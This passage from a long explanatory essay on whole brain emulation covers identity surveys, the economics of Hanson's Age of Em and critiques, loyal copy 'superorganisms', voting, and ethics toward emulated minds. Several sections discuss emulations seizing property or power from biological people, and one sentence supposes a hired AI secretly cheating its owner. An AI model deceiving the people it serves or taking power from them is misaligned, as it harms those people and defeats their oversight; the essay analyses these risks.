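So 16 of the 22 at least leaned towards yes. McKenzie and colleagues warn that they recruited through professional networks and from the speakers at one conference, that people in the field have financial and personal reasons for optimism, and that some may have given answers they thought colleagues would like. Even in this group, nearly a quarter leaned towards no. McKenzie and colleagues also regret combining "mostly" and "fully" in one option, because someone who is mostly convinced may still have serious doubts.

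In a survey of cryonicists, about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 40.1% said that someone would die if she used a teleporter that destroyed her and built an exact copy from new matter, while 35.2% said that she would survive.

In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% said that a person would survive teleportation and 31% said that the person would die. Chalmers reports that 67% of those who favoured a psychological view of identity chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological one. Fewer philosophers would probably say that a person survives as an emulation, because a teleporter produces a living brain and some philosophers doubt that software can be conscious.

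None of these groups represents the general public, and opinion could change quickly once emulations exist. Chalmers expects that if friends and relatives went through gradual replacement and said they felt the same, most people would come to believe that they had survived. But their word would be poor evidence because, as one of the practitioners pointed out, a faithful emulation would keep the original person's attitude to its survival, whether that was an enthusiast's confidence or a sceptic's unease.

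Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, give social acceptance a larger role, treating identity after emulation as something society constructs. This could explain how an emulation might keep Nora's name and her place in the family. It is less helpful to Nora before the scan, because her family could be completely convinced that she woke up and still be wrong.

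### What should someone who is unsure do?

Nora doesn't have to settle the philosophy before she decides, but she does have to consider what she would lose if the pessimists are right. Her chance of surviving a destructive scan is roughly:

chance that the emulation works × chance that it is conscious if it works × chance that it is her if it is conscious

If she puts each of these at 50%, her chance of survival is one in eight. If she is healthy and expects to live another 45 years, she would need to expect about 360 equally good years as an emulation to break even. If she has a week to live, she would need only eight weeks. The percentages are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them. A destructive scan is a terrible gamble for a healthy person who is unsure, but may be reasonable for someone who is about to die anyway.

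The calculation leaves out some downsides. The money could go to Nora's family instead. The emulation could also have a bad life, for instance if whoever controlled its computer treated it cruelly. McKenzie and colleagues note that this should worry people more if they believe the emulation would be them. And if it is conscious but isn't Nora, she will have created another person who has to live with the result.

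Anyone unsure whether she would survive as an emulation should prefer a harmless scanner, if one is invented, to a destructive one. If the biological view is right, keeping the original alive saves her life. Some supporters of branching prefer to destroy the original, because otherwise one of the two branches will still grow old and die, but keeping the original alive gives that branch more years. Only the strict rule against branching counts against the harmless scanner, and few people would accept that a harmless scan had killed them.

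For now, the practical choice for a person is whether to have her brain preserved after death, and how. Someone who holds the wide psychological view should choose whichever method best preserves the connections in her brain, which may well involve aldehydes. Someone who thinks she is an animal or a brain has more reason to choose cryonics without aldehydes, because she needs tissue that doctors might one day revive.

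On average, the practitioners gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. They gave 53% to rebuilding the body with molecular machines and 23% to repairing the cells. Some versions of rebuilding would use new atoms, and with those Nora would face the same question about whether the person who woke up was her.

She can also leave instructions, such as to try biological revival or gradual replacement before cutting up her brain. But the organisation storing her brain might fail before anyone develops those methods.

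## Would emulation mainly amplify people who already exist?

Emulation would most clearly amplify an existing person if a single emulation of her ran faster than a biological brain, kept its memories and owned the computer it ran on. The most profitable uses would probably involve copying, resetting and editing minds, which would mostly create new people or enrich whoever owns the computers.

The claim that emulation amplifies existing people can mean three things. The first is that the scanned person gets more time to think. Sotala argues for part of this by listing speed among the advantages of a digital mind. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes the change from the scanned person's point of view. After a destructive scan, his character Alice wakes up on a virtual mountainside, free of her chronic back pain, and compares the experience to moving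 to another country.

In the second, social version, power and output go to existing people rather than to new kinds of mind. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* opens with the similar idea of running AI safety researchers faster instead of building an artificial one.

In the third version, emulations would start out with human motives, so a world full of them would still be recognisably ours. One participant in the same discussion adds that we know roughly how human minds work and can usually tell when something is wrong with one.

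Together, the three versions depend on five premises:

- The emulation is the scanned person, or matters to her as much as her own future does.
- It is accurate.
- It owns its work and its computer.
- Many people can afford one.
- Its values stay much the same when it runs fast or changes itself.

The first premise depends on which theory of personal identity is right. On the second, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that an inaccurate emulation might be like someone drunk or insane, and running such a mind faster wouldn't amplify anyone.

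### Ten copies for a year

Suppose technicians scan Nora and run ten emulations of her at five times human speed for a year. Together they do 10 × 5 = 50 years of thinking. How much of that does Nora get?

| | Every copy counts as Nora | The copies are new people |
|---|---|---|
| The scan killed her | 50 years, as ten separate stretches of 5 | None, and she loses the rest of her own life |
| She survived the scan | 51 years, including 1 in her own body | 1 year, the same as without the scan |

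The computers do the same work in all four cases, but Nora gets between 0 and 51 years. If Parfit is right, there is also an intermediate answer, in which none of the copies is Nora but each gives her what matters in survival.

Even if every copy is Nora, each one experiences only five of the fifty years and remembers nothing of what the other nine did. Sotala mentions proposals for joining minds, but nobody knows how to combine ten sets of memories into one. If Nora wanted to master a subject that takes fifty years to learn, she would do better with one emulation running for ten years. At the price estimated earlier, either plan would cost about $3.5 billion.

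The copies would also have to share Nora's money and relationships. If she had $1 million in savings, each of the ten would get $100,000, and all ten would remember marrying the same man.

If Nora survives and the copies are new people, she gets no extra time, but she may get ten colleagues who understand her projects and start with her goals. They would increase her influence, as good staff would, for as long as they wanted to help. That might not be long, because each copy would remember planning to delegate the dull work and might resent having to do it.

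### Speeding up, copying and editing

Speeding up one mind is the clearest way to amplify an existing person, because there is still one set of memories and one bank account, and nobody has to decide which copy is Nora. But the benefit may be smaller than it sounds. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), Jeff Kaufman doubts that thinking speed usually limits people's ability to come up with good ideas.

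Kaufman expects more from saved copies, because an operator could save someone at her creative best and start from that same state for an hour on each new problem. The operator could also assure some copies that an assumption is true and others that it is false, so that doubt wouldn't distract any of them from following the idea. Researchers could run experiments with the same person as both the treatment group and the control group.

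Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a similar method. The operator regularly saves an emulation's state, finds the save from when it was most productive, runs a new copy of that save for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. He thinks this might multiply productivity several times over.

If a company saved an emulation of Nora on a good morning and ran a separate copy for one hour on each of 100,000 tasks, it would get 100,000 hours of work. That is fifty years at 2,000 hours a year, or about a whole career. But each copy would stop after its hour, so even if every copy is Nora, she would never remember more than one extra hour.

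Employers would have a strong reason to work this way. At $8,000 per experienced hour, an emulation that works eight hours out of every 24 costs $24,000 per working hour, while a copy that starts rested and ends when the work does costs $8,000. In *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) likewise estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects them to do most of the work, though they would lose the chance to learn from it. He also thinks emulations would see the end of such a copy as a part of their lives they had chosen not to remember.

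Karnofsky's second sketch shows how that could go wrong. A man orders a temporary copy to help him meet a deadline, goes to sleep, and wakes up as the copy. The original explains that the copy will write half a report, have dinner with friends and go to sleep, and that tomorrow someone with all his memories except today's will carry on. The copy thinks this might be dying. If he refuses, he can retire to a community that runs very slowly, or stay at full speed as a kind of twin, in which case neither of them may make a temporary copy again. The two men had the same opinions the night before, but they now disagree because the copy has to give up his future so that the original can have the finished report.

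Editing would change the person most. Sotala suggests an emulation could remove the effects of boredom and tiredness, or add a new mental faculty that handles computer code as the visual cortex handles sight. Nora might be glad to stop getting tired. But boredom also helps people recognize when to leave a job, and an employer might prefer her without it. Sotala's example of the danger is an emulation that ends its distress about friends dying by making itself believe they are always alive, and afterwards may not want to correct the belief.

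Hanson expects only limited editing, because brains are complex and nobody understands them well enough to redesign them. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely but may lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting. That could be a very large loss for a particular person.

Education also changes people, and no sharp line separates it from editing. Still, if Nora studies law and becomes more cautious, she can usually say what changed her mind, and she can disagree with it. She has no such role in the process Shulman describes, in which experimenters try different changes on thousands or millions of copies, test them, keep the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. After ten rounds, the result would descend from Nora, but the experimenters would have chosen its character for its test scores.

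### Who would go first?

Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers. Later, companies would scan younger people, who learn more easily. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, reports that he expects nearly all emulations to come from a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand. A thousand people would be about one in eight million of those alive today.

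Scanning only a few people could be enough, because copying an emulation is much cheaper than scanning a person. A company that wanted a thousand lawyers would scan one excellent lawyer and run a thousand copies of her. It would also choose carefully whom to scan, since a senior professional costs about $200 an hour and an emulation costs at least $8,000 an hour.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why companies wouldn't then choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little life outside work. Hanson thinks emulations would likely be smart, conscientious, agreeable, religious and married, among other traits. He pictures people with richer private lives than Caplan does, but neither group would be typical of humanity. Any human motives that emulations kept would be those of the people employers had picked.

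Karnofsky imagines a different beginning, in which adventurous rich people and the terminally ill become digital first. As the price falls, employers make job offers conditional on becoming digital, so that new staff can keep up with their colleagues. Young adults convert, their parents follow so they can still spend time together, and families with small children hesitate longest. Eventually nearly everyone has converted. This could happen because the customers want a digital life for themselves, which they can't get from a copy of someone else, such as an excellent lawyer.

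The available computing power supports Hanson's picture, at least at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast of AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, all of them could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. Running one emulation for each of eight billion people would take 160 trillion chips, or 1.6 million times the 100 million forecast for the end of 2027. Until costs fall enormously, the premise that many people can afford an emulation is false.

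### Who would own the computer?

An emulation that doesn't own the computer it runs on depends on the owner to keep existing. In a July 2016 Econlib post, Caplan points out that humans would at first control which brains were copied and what circumstances the copies woke up in. He expects that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard emulations as human, and concludes that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves".

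Hanson replies that slavery is possible but wouldn't be very profitable, because competition would push emulations' wages down close to the cost of running them, leaving little for an owner to take. This might discourage an owner who only wanted money, but it wouldn't protect emulations from one who wanted obedience.

Low wages would also limit what a free emulation could gain. If Nora's emulation earns $40,000 an hour and pays $40,000 an hour for its computer, it can keep running but can't save anything. Most of the benefit of its work would go to its customers and the owners of the chips.

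Legal ownership would help. Sotala suggests that the law might treat an emulation as the same person as before the scan, so Nora's emulation would keep her savings and could earn money. But whoever ran its virtual world would still have unusual power over it. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* describes software that could return a whole community, including the people in it, to an earlier state whenever a new party took power or a different religion became dominant. The same tool could protect human rights permanently, but an owner could also use it to make an emulation forget any conclusion the owner disliked, however long the emulation had to think.

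Bad outcomes of this kind could still satisfy the social version of the claim. The owners of the computers would be people who already exist, and emulation would give far more power to them, but not to the people whose brains they used.

### Would an emulation's values last?

In a June 2016 post on Econlib, Caplan argues that speed makes conflict between emulations and humans more likely. If emulations live through years in a single day, many of their generations pass during one of ours. Even a small risk of conflict in each generation adds up, and within a few generations emulations might stop identifying with us at all.

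The size of this effect depends on the speed. Suppose the risk is 5% per generation, and a generation lasts 25 years. At five times human speed, emulations live through five generations' worth of time during one human generation, and the total risk is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

At 1,000 times human speed, a thousand generations pass and conflict is practically certain. The 5% risk per generation is an invented figure, and real risks would vary between generations, but Caplan's worry is clearly much weaker at the speeds that seem possible on existing chips.

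Changing values don't necessarily count against the personal version, since Nora's values would have changed with age anyway. If her emulation changes as she would have, only sooner, it is still living her life. But even a natural change could be a serious problem for biological people who were counting on the emulation to look after their interests.

Shulman's solution is to limit how long each copy runs. Testers would thoroughly examine a saved emulation to find out what it was loyal to. Copies of it would then work briefly, agree to be deleted before their values could change, and be replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. This might keep the emulation's values stable, but it would also take away the extra years that made emulation attractive to the person in the first place.

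Even stable human values might not be good enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that people are obviously more trustworthy than AI systems, and doubts even more that a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. No one has yet had a hundred copies of themselves working for them, so we have little evidence about how that would affect someone.

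Competition would add to the pressure. Shulman warns that if a change made emulations more productive but risked insanity or different values, the groups that accepted the risk could outbid the others for computers. Careful groups might then have to take the same risk or disappear. He thinks that after enough rounds of this, emulations could come to want things that people today would find worthless.

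### What if the copies acted as one?

Shulman argues mainly that copies of one person might form a "superorganism", a group whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some copies might be willing because they think a person survives as long as any copy of her does. Others might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so many times if another copy could take up her life afterwards.

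Unlike ordinary organisations, such a group could use the system of short-lived copies without anyone trying to escape. It could staff an army, police force and civil service with copies of one loyal person, and perhaps assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman notes that a government could use these abilities to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent dictatorship. Two rival governments could also use joint teams of their copies to check that neither was breaking a treaty.

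His most alarming example is a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its computers and replace the lost copies, so the losses would be much like everyday deletion for its members.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that teams and companies often achieve strong loyalty but nations achieve much less, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them in different ways, and a group that keeps returning to one saved state loses much of what its members learn. Emulations could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property and contracts. A copy could even agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including that it would end when it could no longer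 pay for its computer. Hanson concludes that groups with shared values might be somewhat larger than today's but wouldn't take over the world.

Hanson's argument is convincing against a single superorganism that runs everything, but less reassuring about a single ruler. Dictators have always needed generals and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A dictator with ten thousand copies of himself, or of one devoted officer, would need far fewer other people. The copies wouldn't have to share every value, as long as they stayed loyal through a short working life. Hanson says in his book that emulations would make strong central rulers more feasible, partly because a ruler could put short-lived copies in positions of trust.

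Sotala observes that the copies in a group like this might also control a large share of the world's wealth together, even if each were poor, provided they could cooperate. In that case emulation would have amplified an existing person, perhaps more than any earlier technology, and left almost everyone else weaker.

### When would the claim be true?

The claim that emulation would amplify the person who is scanned is most plausible for someone who is about to die, can afford a computer, and wants a single emulation that runs a few times faster than a biological brain and is never reset. Even then, the claim is false if the emulation isn't conscious or isn't the same person. It is probably also false for a healthy person facing a destructive scan, or for someone whose employer mainly runs her emulation for an hour at a time.

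The social version would be true in a way most people would welcome only if ownership were widespread and each person's number of copies were limited. A law could permit each person one running emulation, but a copy is only a file, and Hanson notes that regulating copying would require strong surveillance. The social version also assumes that emulations do a large share of the world's work, which looks unlikely now that AI can do so much of it more cheaply.

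The third version could hold for unedited emulations that live for a few decades among other people, in conditions a human could tolerate. It becomes much less likely once companies compete by editing minds. Shulman therefore suggests selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, so that they could limit the competition before it changed them. This would give enormous influence to whoever selected the emulations.

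## What would happen to people who are never emulated?

Biological people would probably lose most of their wages once emulations could do their work for less. They would then have to live on what they owned or on what governments gave them. Robin Hanson, who has written about this since 1994, expects most of them to become comfortable retirees in an economy they no longer run. His critics doubt that these retirees would keep their property. AI may also take over most of the work before anyone builds a human emulation.

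### Hanson's argument

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The original would keep her job, possessions and spouse, and the copy would have to start from scratch. If she doesn't mind having a copy around, she agrees as long as she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. If lawyers' wages are high enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its salary.

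The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, until the wage reaches the lowest income that any capable emulated lawyer will accept for a copy. Most may stop agreeing to be copied long before then, but one who keeps agreeing can fill the whole profession. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever, mostly copies of one woman, and many of the previous lawyers would be out of work. In trades that no emulation knows yet, investors could lend copies money for training.

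Hanson therefore expects wages to fall close to the cost of running a copy. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he puts nearly all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the computer and its supporting utilities. This assumes that companies have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs and found about a thousand useful small changes to make to their minds.

Hanson expects total output to grow extremely fast. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says a typical factory needs only a few months to make goods worth as much as the factory itself. If factories could make everything that factories need, the economy could double every few months, instead of every fifteen years or so as it does now. Factories can't make human workers, who take decades to grow up, but an emulated worker needs only another computer, which a factory can make. The book estimates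 that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks.

Biological people would earn almost nothing from work in this economy, but at the start they would own all the land, companies and patents. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink, but their total wealth would grow. Hanson told his readers in 1994 that they could stop working "yet get richer and richer".

In this argument, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, that people can copy them freely but can't redesign them much, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He says he chose such settings either because they seemed most likely or because they were simple to analyse. His most important assumption is that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. He defended it by pointing out that AI's share of world income was tiny and had long been rising very slowly.

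### When would an emulation undercut a human worker?

At the running costs estimated earlier, an hour of an emulation's work costs between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed. A skilled professional costs about $200. The emulation's cost would have to fall 40 to 200 times, and the number of halvings needed is

log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 to log₂(200) ≈ 7.6

If the cost halved every two years, this would take 11 to 15 years. The table applies the same calculation to lower wages. It only illustrates the arithmetic, since nobody can yet build a human emulation at any price.

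| Human wage per hour | Fall in cost needed | Halvings | Years, at two years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 40 to 200 times | 5.3 to 7.6 | 11 to 15 |
| $20 | 400 to 2,000 times | 8.6 to 11.0 | 17 to 22 |
| $2 | 4,000 to 20,000 times | 12.0 to 14.3 | 24 to 29 |

A two-year halving time may be optimistic, because memory speed, one of the main limits on emulation, has improved only 1.6-fold every two years, or about one doubling every three. If halving takes three years, the first row becomes 16 to 23 years. The hardware would also have to use much less power before an emulation could compete with a $200-an-hour professional, because the electricity alone would cost about $360 an hour at the efficiency of the best small brain-like system described earlier.

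Well-paid desk workers would lose their jobs first. Hanson similarly predicted in 1994 that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers', because early emulations would lack good bodies.

Wages would keep falling after the crossing point. If an emulation cost $200 an hour to run and that cost halved every two years, it would cost $6.25 an hour ten years later. Even if the wage were four times that, it would be only $25. A biological professional could still find work at that rate, but only briefly.

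### Who would gain and who would lose?

Biological people as a group could own a much smaller share of the economy and still be richer. If their share of world income fell from 100% to 20% while output grew tenfold, they would have twice as much as before. In a 2016 post on Econlib, Bryan Caplan therefore objects to Hanson's description of them as "marginalized". He says nobody would call subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing, no matter how few of them sat on company boards.

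But an average can hide large differences between people. Suppose a nurse and a dentist each earn $50,000 from work, and the dentist also gets $25,000 a year from $500,000 in shares. Emulations and robots then take both jobs, and fast growth raises the return on shares from 5% to 20%. The dentist's income rises from $75,000 to $100,000, while the nurse's falls to zero.

Many people are in the nurse's position, because their most valuable asset is their ability to work. Hanson proposes that people exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds before the change comes. He admits that many might not do so and might later expect politicians to fix the mistake. Someone with low or uncertain wages would also have little to sell.

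What people owned would matter too. Competition should push down profits on anything factories can mass-produce, including chips. Owners of good land, mineral deposits and power station sites would be better protected, because nobody can copy those assets.

The same scarcity could hurt everyone who has to buy land or electricity. Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities, so land prices might soar there and change much less elsewhere. High electricity prices would be harder to avoid. Suppose engineers cut an emulation's power use tenfold, to 360 kilowatts, and the emulation earns $200 an hour. Ignoring the cost of its chips, it could pay up to 56 cents per kilowatt-hour, over five times the ten cents assumed earlier, and households on the same grid would have to match its bid. New power stations would bring the price back down, but they take time to build. Hanson also remarks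 that an economy run by machines wouldn't need nature and so wouldn't be limited by environmental damage. Such damage would still limit people, who need air and food.

Taxes could make up for much of this. Hanson thinks governments would do better to tax emulations and copying, and give the money to those who lose out, than to ban them. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole world produces today. However, an emulation that earned only enough to pay for its computer couldn't pay a tax as well. A tax on copies, like a licence fee, would make each copy more expensive, so there would be fewer of them and wages would stay somewhat higher. Hanson points out that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. Emulations could also avoid a tax by moving to another country over a data cable, though a tax on land would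 be harder to escape.

### Would the economy really grow that fast?

Caplan thinks Hanson's growth forecast is the craziest claim in the book. One of Hanson's arguments for it is that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Caplan answers that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources. He adds that humans would have to do any essential tasks that emulations did badly, and would do them at their usual pace. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate, so that the economy doubled every seven or eight years.

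Caplan is persuasive about the speed of growth, because if a new power station takes two years to build, the economy can't keep doubling every month once it has used up the spare electricity. Hanson also relies on two past jumps in growth, in which farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones and industrial economies much faster again, but two jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third.

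Wages would still fall if growth were slow. The lawyer's copies would undercut other lawyers even if the economy grew no faster than it does now, and there would be less new wealth to make up for the lost pay. People who depended on their wages would do worse in Caplan's version than in Hanson's, except for those who could do the tasks that were limiting growth, who might earn a lot.

A reader on Econlib asked what the emulations' output would be for, since most of them would spend nearly all their time working. Hanson replied that an economy near subsistence mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. So a thousandfold rise in output wouldn't mean a thousand times as many houses or meals for biological people. They would benefit to the extent that their investments earned money to spend on such things.

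### Would their property be safe?

Hanson compares biological people to today's retirees. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because retirees are their parents and friends. He admits that emulations wouldn't expect to become biological the way workers today expect to retire. But he thinks retired emulations would be vulnerable in similar ways, so working emulations would have reason to keep the rules.

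Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic. Its author expects such clever emulations to find a way to take all the income from biological people, who would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. Emulations could do this without outright theft, by changing the tax system or designing investments that no biological person understood well enough to refuse.

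Caplan's point that small risks add up over many fast generations applies to property too. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of taking that property, the chance would be around 40% per human year. That requires about 100 generations a year. At five times human speed, the annual chance would be only about 0.1%. But Caplan expects owners to choose emulations so docile that they would pose no serious threat.

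Hanson thinks the best protection is to let emulations live, work, lend and trade with everyone else. He observes that short people don't kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he warns against banishing emulations to space or the sea, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily. This limits how heavy his own proposed tax could be, although even a light tax could raise a great deal if the economy grew fast.

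Friendship would be difficult between people living at very different speeds. Emulations running at five times human speed could still work with biological people, so integration is much more plausible at that speed than at the 1,000 times that Hanson thinks would be typical.

War might be a bigger danger than theft. Hanson expects emulations' large cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. A few large bombs could destroy nearly all the emulations if they lived in a handful of cities, according to an article in Scientific American. Biological people living elsewhere might survive the bombs but lose the economy that supported them.

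### Votes when one side can multiply

If every emulation had a vote, anyone with enough money could buy an election. At $200 an hour each, running a million copies of a loyal supporter for an hour on polling day would cost $200 million.

Hanson agrees that giving each emulation one vote would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by speed. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed would get a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could gain much by filling the electoral roll with cheap, slow copies. Enforcing this would require intrusive monitoring. It would also give a typical emulation, running at 1,000 times human speed, a thousand votes. In a country with ten million biological voters, just over 10,000 such emulations would hold a majority of the votes.

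Other rules would protect biological people better. All the copies of one original could share a single vote, or biological citizens could have their own chamber of parliament with a veto over changes to property law. But emulations would do most of the work and produce most of the wealth, and they might not accept such rules for long. Ruling minorities have kept power in situations like this before, usually by force, but biological people might not have the stronger army.

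### Years of politics in weeks

Biological voters would also have trouble keeping up. The table shows how the same events would look from each side.

| Emulations' speed | A four-year term of an emulated government lasts, in ordinary time | A six-month public consultation feels, to emulations, like |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 9.6 months | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 15 days | 50 years |
| 1,000 times | 35 hours | 500 years |

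If emulations ran at five times human speed, emulated and biological people could probably share a parliament, though the emulated members would find it slow. At 100 times, emulations could elect a government and replace it while a biological citizen was on holiday. They would also have good reason to want different courts, because a case that took two years would last 200 years for the emulated party.

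Investing would become harder too. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A woman whose savings grew 100-fold in that time would be much richer than before, but her share of the world's wealth would have fallen by a factor of about 40. She couldn't follow the markets herself, so she would have to hire an emulation or an AI to manage her money, and she would have little chance of noticing if it cheated her.

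Hanson's timetable weakens the promise of a comfortable retirement. Judging from earlier eras, he suggests the age of emulations might last only a year or two in ordinary time, though emulations would experience it as centuries or more. Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* quotes him describing this age as the period before the economy "changes yet again". A forty-year-old would need her property to survive that change and possibly several more, but Hanson's analysis doesn't extend that far.

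### Could people refuse?

Hanson expected strong resistance to emulation. In 1994 he noted that voters already got upset about foreign competition for jobs, and asked how they would react to "machine-people" with strange values. He argued that a ban in one country would only delay emulation, because another country would allow it, and that even a world government might miss secret copying.

Many people also think it would be wrong to create a person just to do a job, especially if that person would cease to exist when the job ended. Hanson's argument would hold even if most people refused to be copied, since a few willing people would be enough. It would not hold if the law limited the number of copies, and Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could prevent wages from collapsing. He doubts that governments could manage the necessary surveillance.

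Enforcing the limit may be easier than he suggests, at least at first. A copy on a disk is easy to hide, but running one would take about 20,000 chips and a great deal of electricity, and governments can find data centres of that size. The limit would get harder to enforce as emulations became cheaper to run, which is also when they would start to threaten most people's wages.

Caplan also has a moral objection. He complains on Econlib that only about 2% of *The Age of Em* concerns biological humans, and says a book that was neutral about whether emulations are people would have devoted half its length to them. In another exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who share his "strange conviction". People who think emulations are conscious may see a huge population of them as a good future, even if biological people play a small part in it,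 while those who think emulations feel nothing will see a world in which almost nobody is left to enjoy the wealth.

### If AI does the work first

An employer who can choose between a person, an emulation and an AI system will hire the cheapest one that does the job well enough. If AI can do an hour of skilled work for $2, a person or an emulation can charge roughly $2 at most for the same work. Emulations would have to become 4,000 to 20,000 times cheaper to compete at that price, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

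The problem is worse than that, because AI and emulations run on similar chips, so cheaper chips make AI cheaper too and the gap stays the same. An emulation could catch up only if its software gained efficiency faster than AI software did, perhaps through the kind of compression that risks losing the person.

AI already does some skilled work well enough to replace people. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, writes that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work that about thirty-five people did at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when he ran it. This is one expert's judgement, and many of his former colleagues reacted badly when he said something similar in October. Nobody can make a claim like this about an emulation.

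Hanson answered in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an Overcoming Bias post written after his book. He argued that old technologies often survive beside new ones when the tasks vary enough, as walking has survived beside cars. AI's big advantage over people is its fast-improving hardware, but emulations would have that too, so they would compete with AI on software alone. Hanson thought brains were so well integrated that artificial software would take a very long time to match them at what they do best. Emulations might even win back jobs that people had lost to computers. He raised his estimated chance that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%, and said the scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

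The argument depends on AI improving gradually, one kind of task at a time. Hanson called it "pretty crazy" to expect a single team to invent a system that was suddenly better than everything else at nearly all mental work. No single team has done that, but general-purpose AI has spread across many kinds of mental work at once, far faster than he expected. People still walk because walking is free and cars can't go everywhere, but an emulation would cost more than AI, so it would need customers willing to pay extra for a human mind, or for a particular person's.

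Much of Hanson's economics still applies if AI takes the place of emulations. Owners can copy AI systems, wages fall towards the cost of running them, and people have to live on capital or transfers. Hanson said in 1994 that the way to prepare for AI was the same as for emulations: own a broad range of assets. Economists now study these questions for AI. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) profiles Anton Korinek, who studies how to share the gains widely and warns that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years.

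If AI systems did the work instead of emulations, ownership of capital would matter even more. Emulations would receive wages, even if they spent nearly all of them on staying alive, whereas an AI system's earnings go to its owner. AI systems also have no votes, so biological people could keep their majority and use it to tax the owners, as long as elections still decided taxes.

Emulated people, like everyone else, would then have to live on capital or transfers, because they couldn't earn enough to pay for their computers. At anything like today's running costs, supporting one for an hour would cost more than many biological people live on in a year.

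### What Hanson thinks now

Hanson still promotes the scenario and spoke about it at a Foresight Institute event in 2026. The institute is a non-profit that supports research on future technologies. He isn't a neutral observer, because he also advises Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly.

When GPT-3 was new, he put the most likely date for human-level AI at around 2150 and thought emulation slightly more likely than language models to get there first. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* lists a 2024 interview in which he discussed human-level AI arriving in 60 to 90 years. In a more recent interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says there is still "a substantial chance" that the first human-level AI will be an emulation, but that he now fears, and perhaps expects, a longer wait than he had hoped. His claim that emulation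 still has a substantial chance of being first is hard to defend given how far AI is ahead of it.

His main worry is now civilisational decline. The podcast The Trajectory describes his warning that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that made earlier civilisations robust, and that ours will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive one. He also sounds less confident that people who are never emulated could retire. In the Info-Tech interview, he says that new forms of life and society come to dominate in the long run, as farmers replaced foragers, and that the old kind of people should try to join the new world as best they can.

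## What would be owed to an emulated person?

If an emulation is conscious, people would owe it much of what they owe anyone else, including not hurting it for their own convenience. If it is also the original person, it should keep that person's property, debts and perhaps marriage. Nobody can currently establish whether either is true, so much of the writing is about how to act without knowing. This writing often starts with animals, because laboratories will probably emulate them first.

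### Virtual mice and flies

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones, which means assuming that an emulated mouse may suffer as a real mouse does. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for the animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Being gentle with software that feels nothing wastes some effort, which is a smaller mistake than being cruel to software that feels pain.

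Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg suggesting that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Either might work for a study of eyesight but not for a test of a new painkiller. The analogy with living animals also leaves open how many emulated animals a laboratory may use. If computing were cheap, an experiment on 20 mice could become one on 20,000 copies.

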